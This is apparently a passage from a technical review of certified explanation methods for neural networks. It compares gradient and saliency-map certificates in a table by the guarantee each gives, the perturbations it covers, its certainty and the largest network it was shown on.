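Smoothing certificates have existed since 2019 and interval certificates for the plain gradient since 2022, so calling certified explanations an open problem is too broad. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* also lists a version of the top-K guarantee for non-Euclidean norms, bounds for methods that explain predictions by removing features, and a method that grows a region around an input in which one explanation remains accurate.

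The open problem is to give a reasonably tight guarantee that holds with certainty for the plain gradient of a network as large as ResNet-50 when every pixel can change by 0.01. None of the methods here does this. Linear bounds hold with certainty, but they already allow very large derivatives on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Smoothing works on large networks, but it certifies a different map, only with high probability, and against a much smaller overall change. Of these certificates, only the interval method's covers changes to the weights.

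In practice, the choice of method depends mostly on the network's size and whether it can be retrained. The table lists only methods that come with a proof.

| Method | Property guaranteed | Changes covered | Certainty | Retraining needed | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-certified training | Limits on each derivative | Each input feature or weight separately (ℓ∞ for inputs) | Certain | Yes | Convolutional, over half a million parameters |
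| Linear relaxation of the gradient | Limits on each derivative | Each input feature separately (ℓ∞) | Certain | No | Six-layer convolutional, on TinyImageNet |
| Exact solver (LipMIP) | Exact largest gradient size | Each input feature separately (ℓ∞) | Certain | No | Three layers, 32 neurons wide |
| Linear bounds with input splitting | Barrier condition on value and gradient | All inputs, in small regions | Certain | No | Hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons |
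| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Overlap of the top K pixels in the averaged map | Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) | High probability, such as 95% | No | ImageNet classifier |
| Pixel certificates | Each pixel's majority label as important or unimportant | Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) | 99.9% in the main tests | No | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 |
| Saliency-robustness | A given map implies a given class | Any input with that map | Certain | No | MNIST classifier |
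| ProGrad | Linear constraints on the gradient | None, as it covers listed inputs only | Certain | Edits some weights | ResNet-152, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 |
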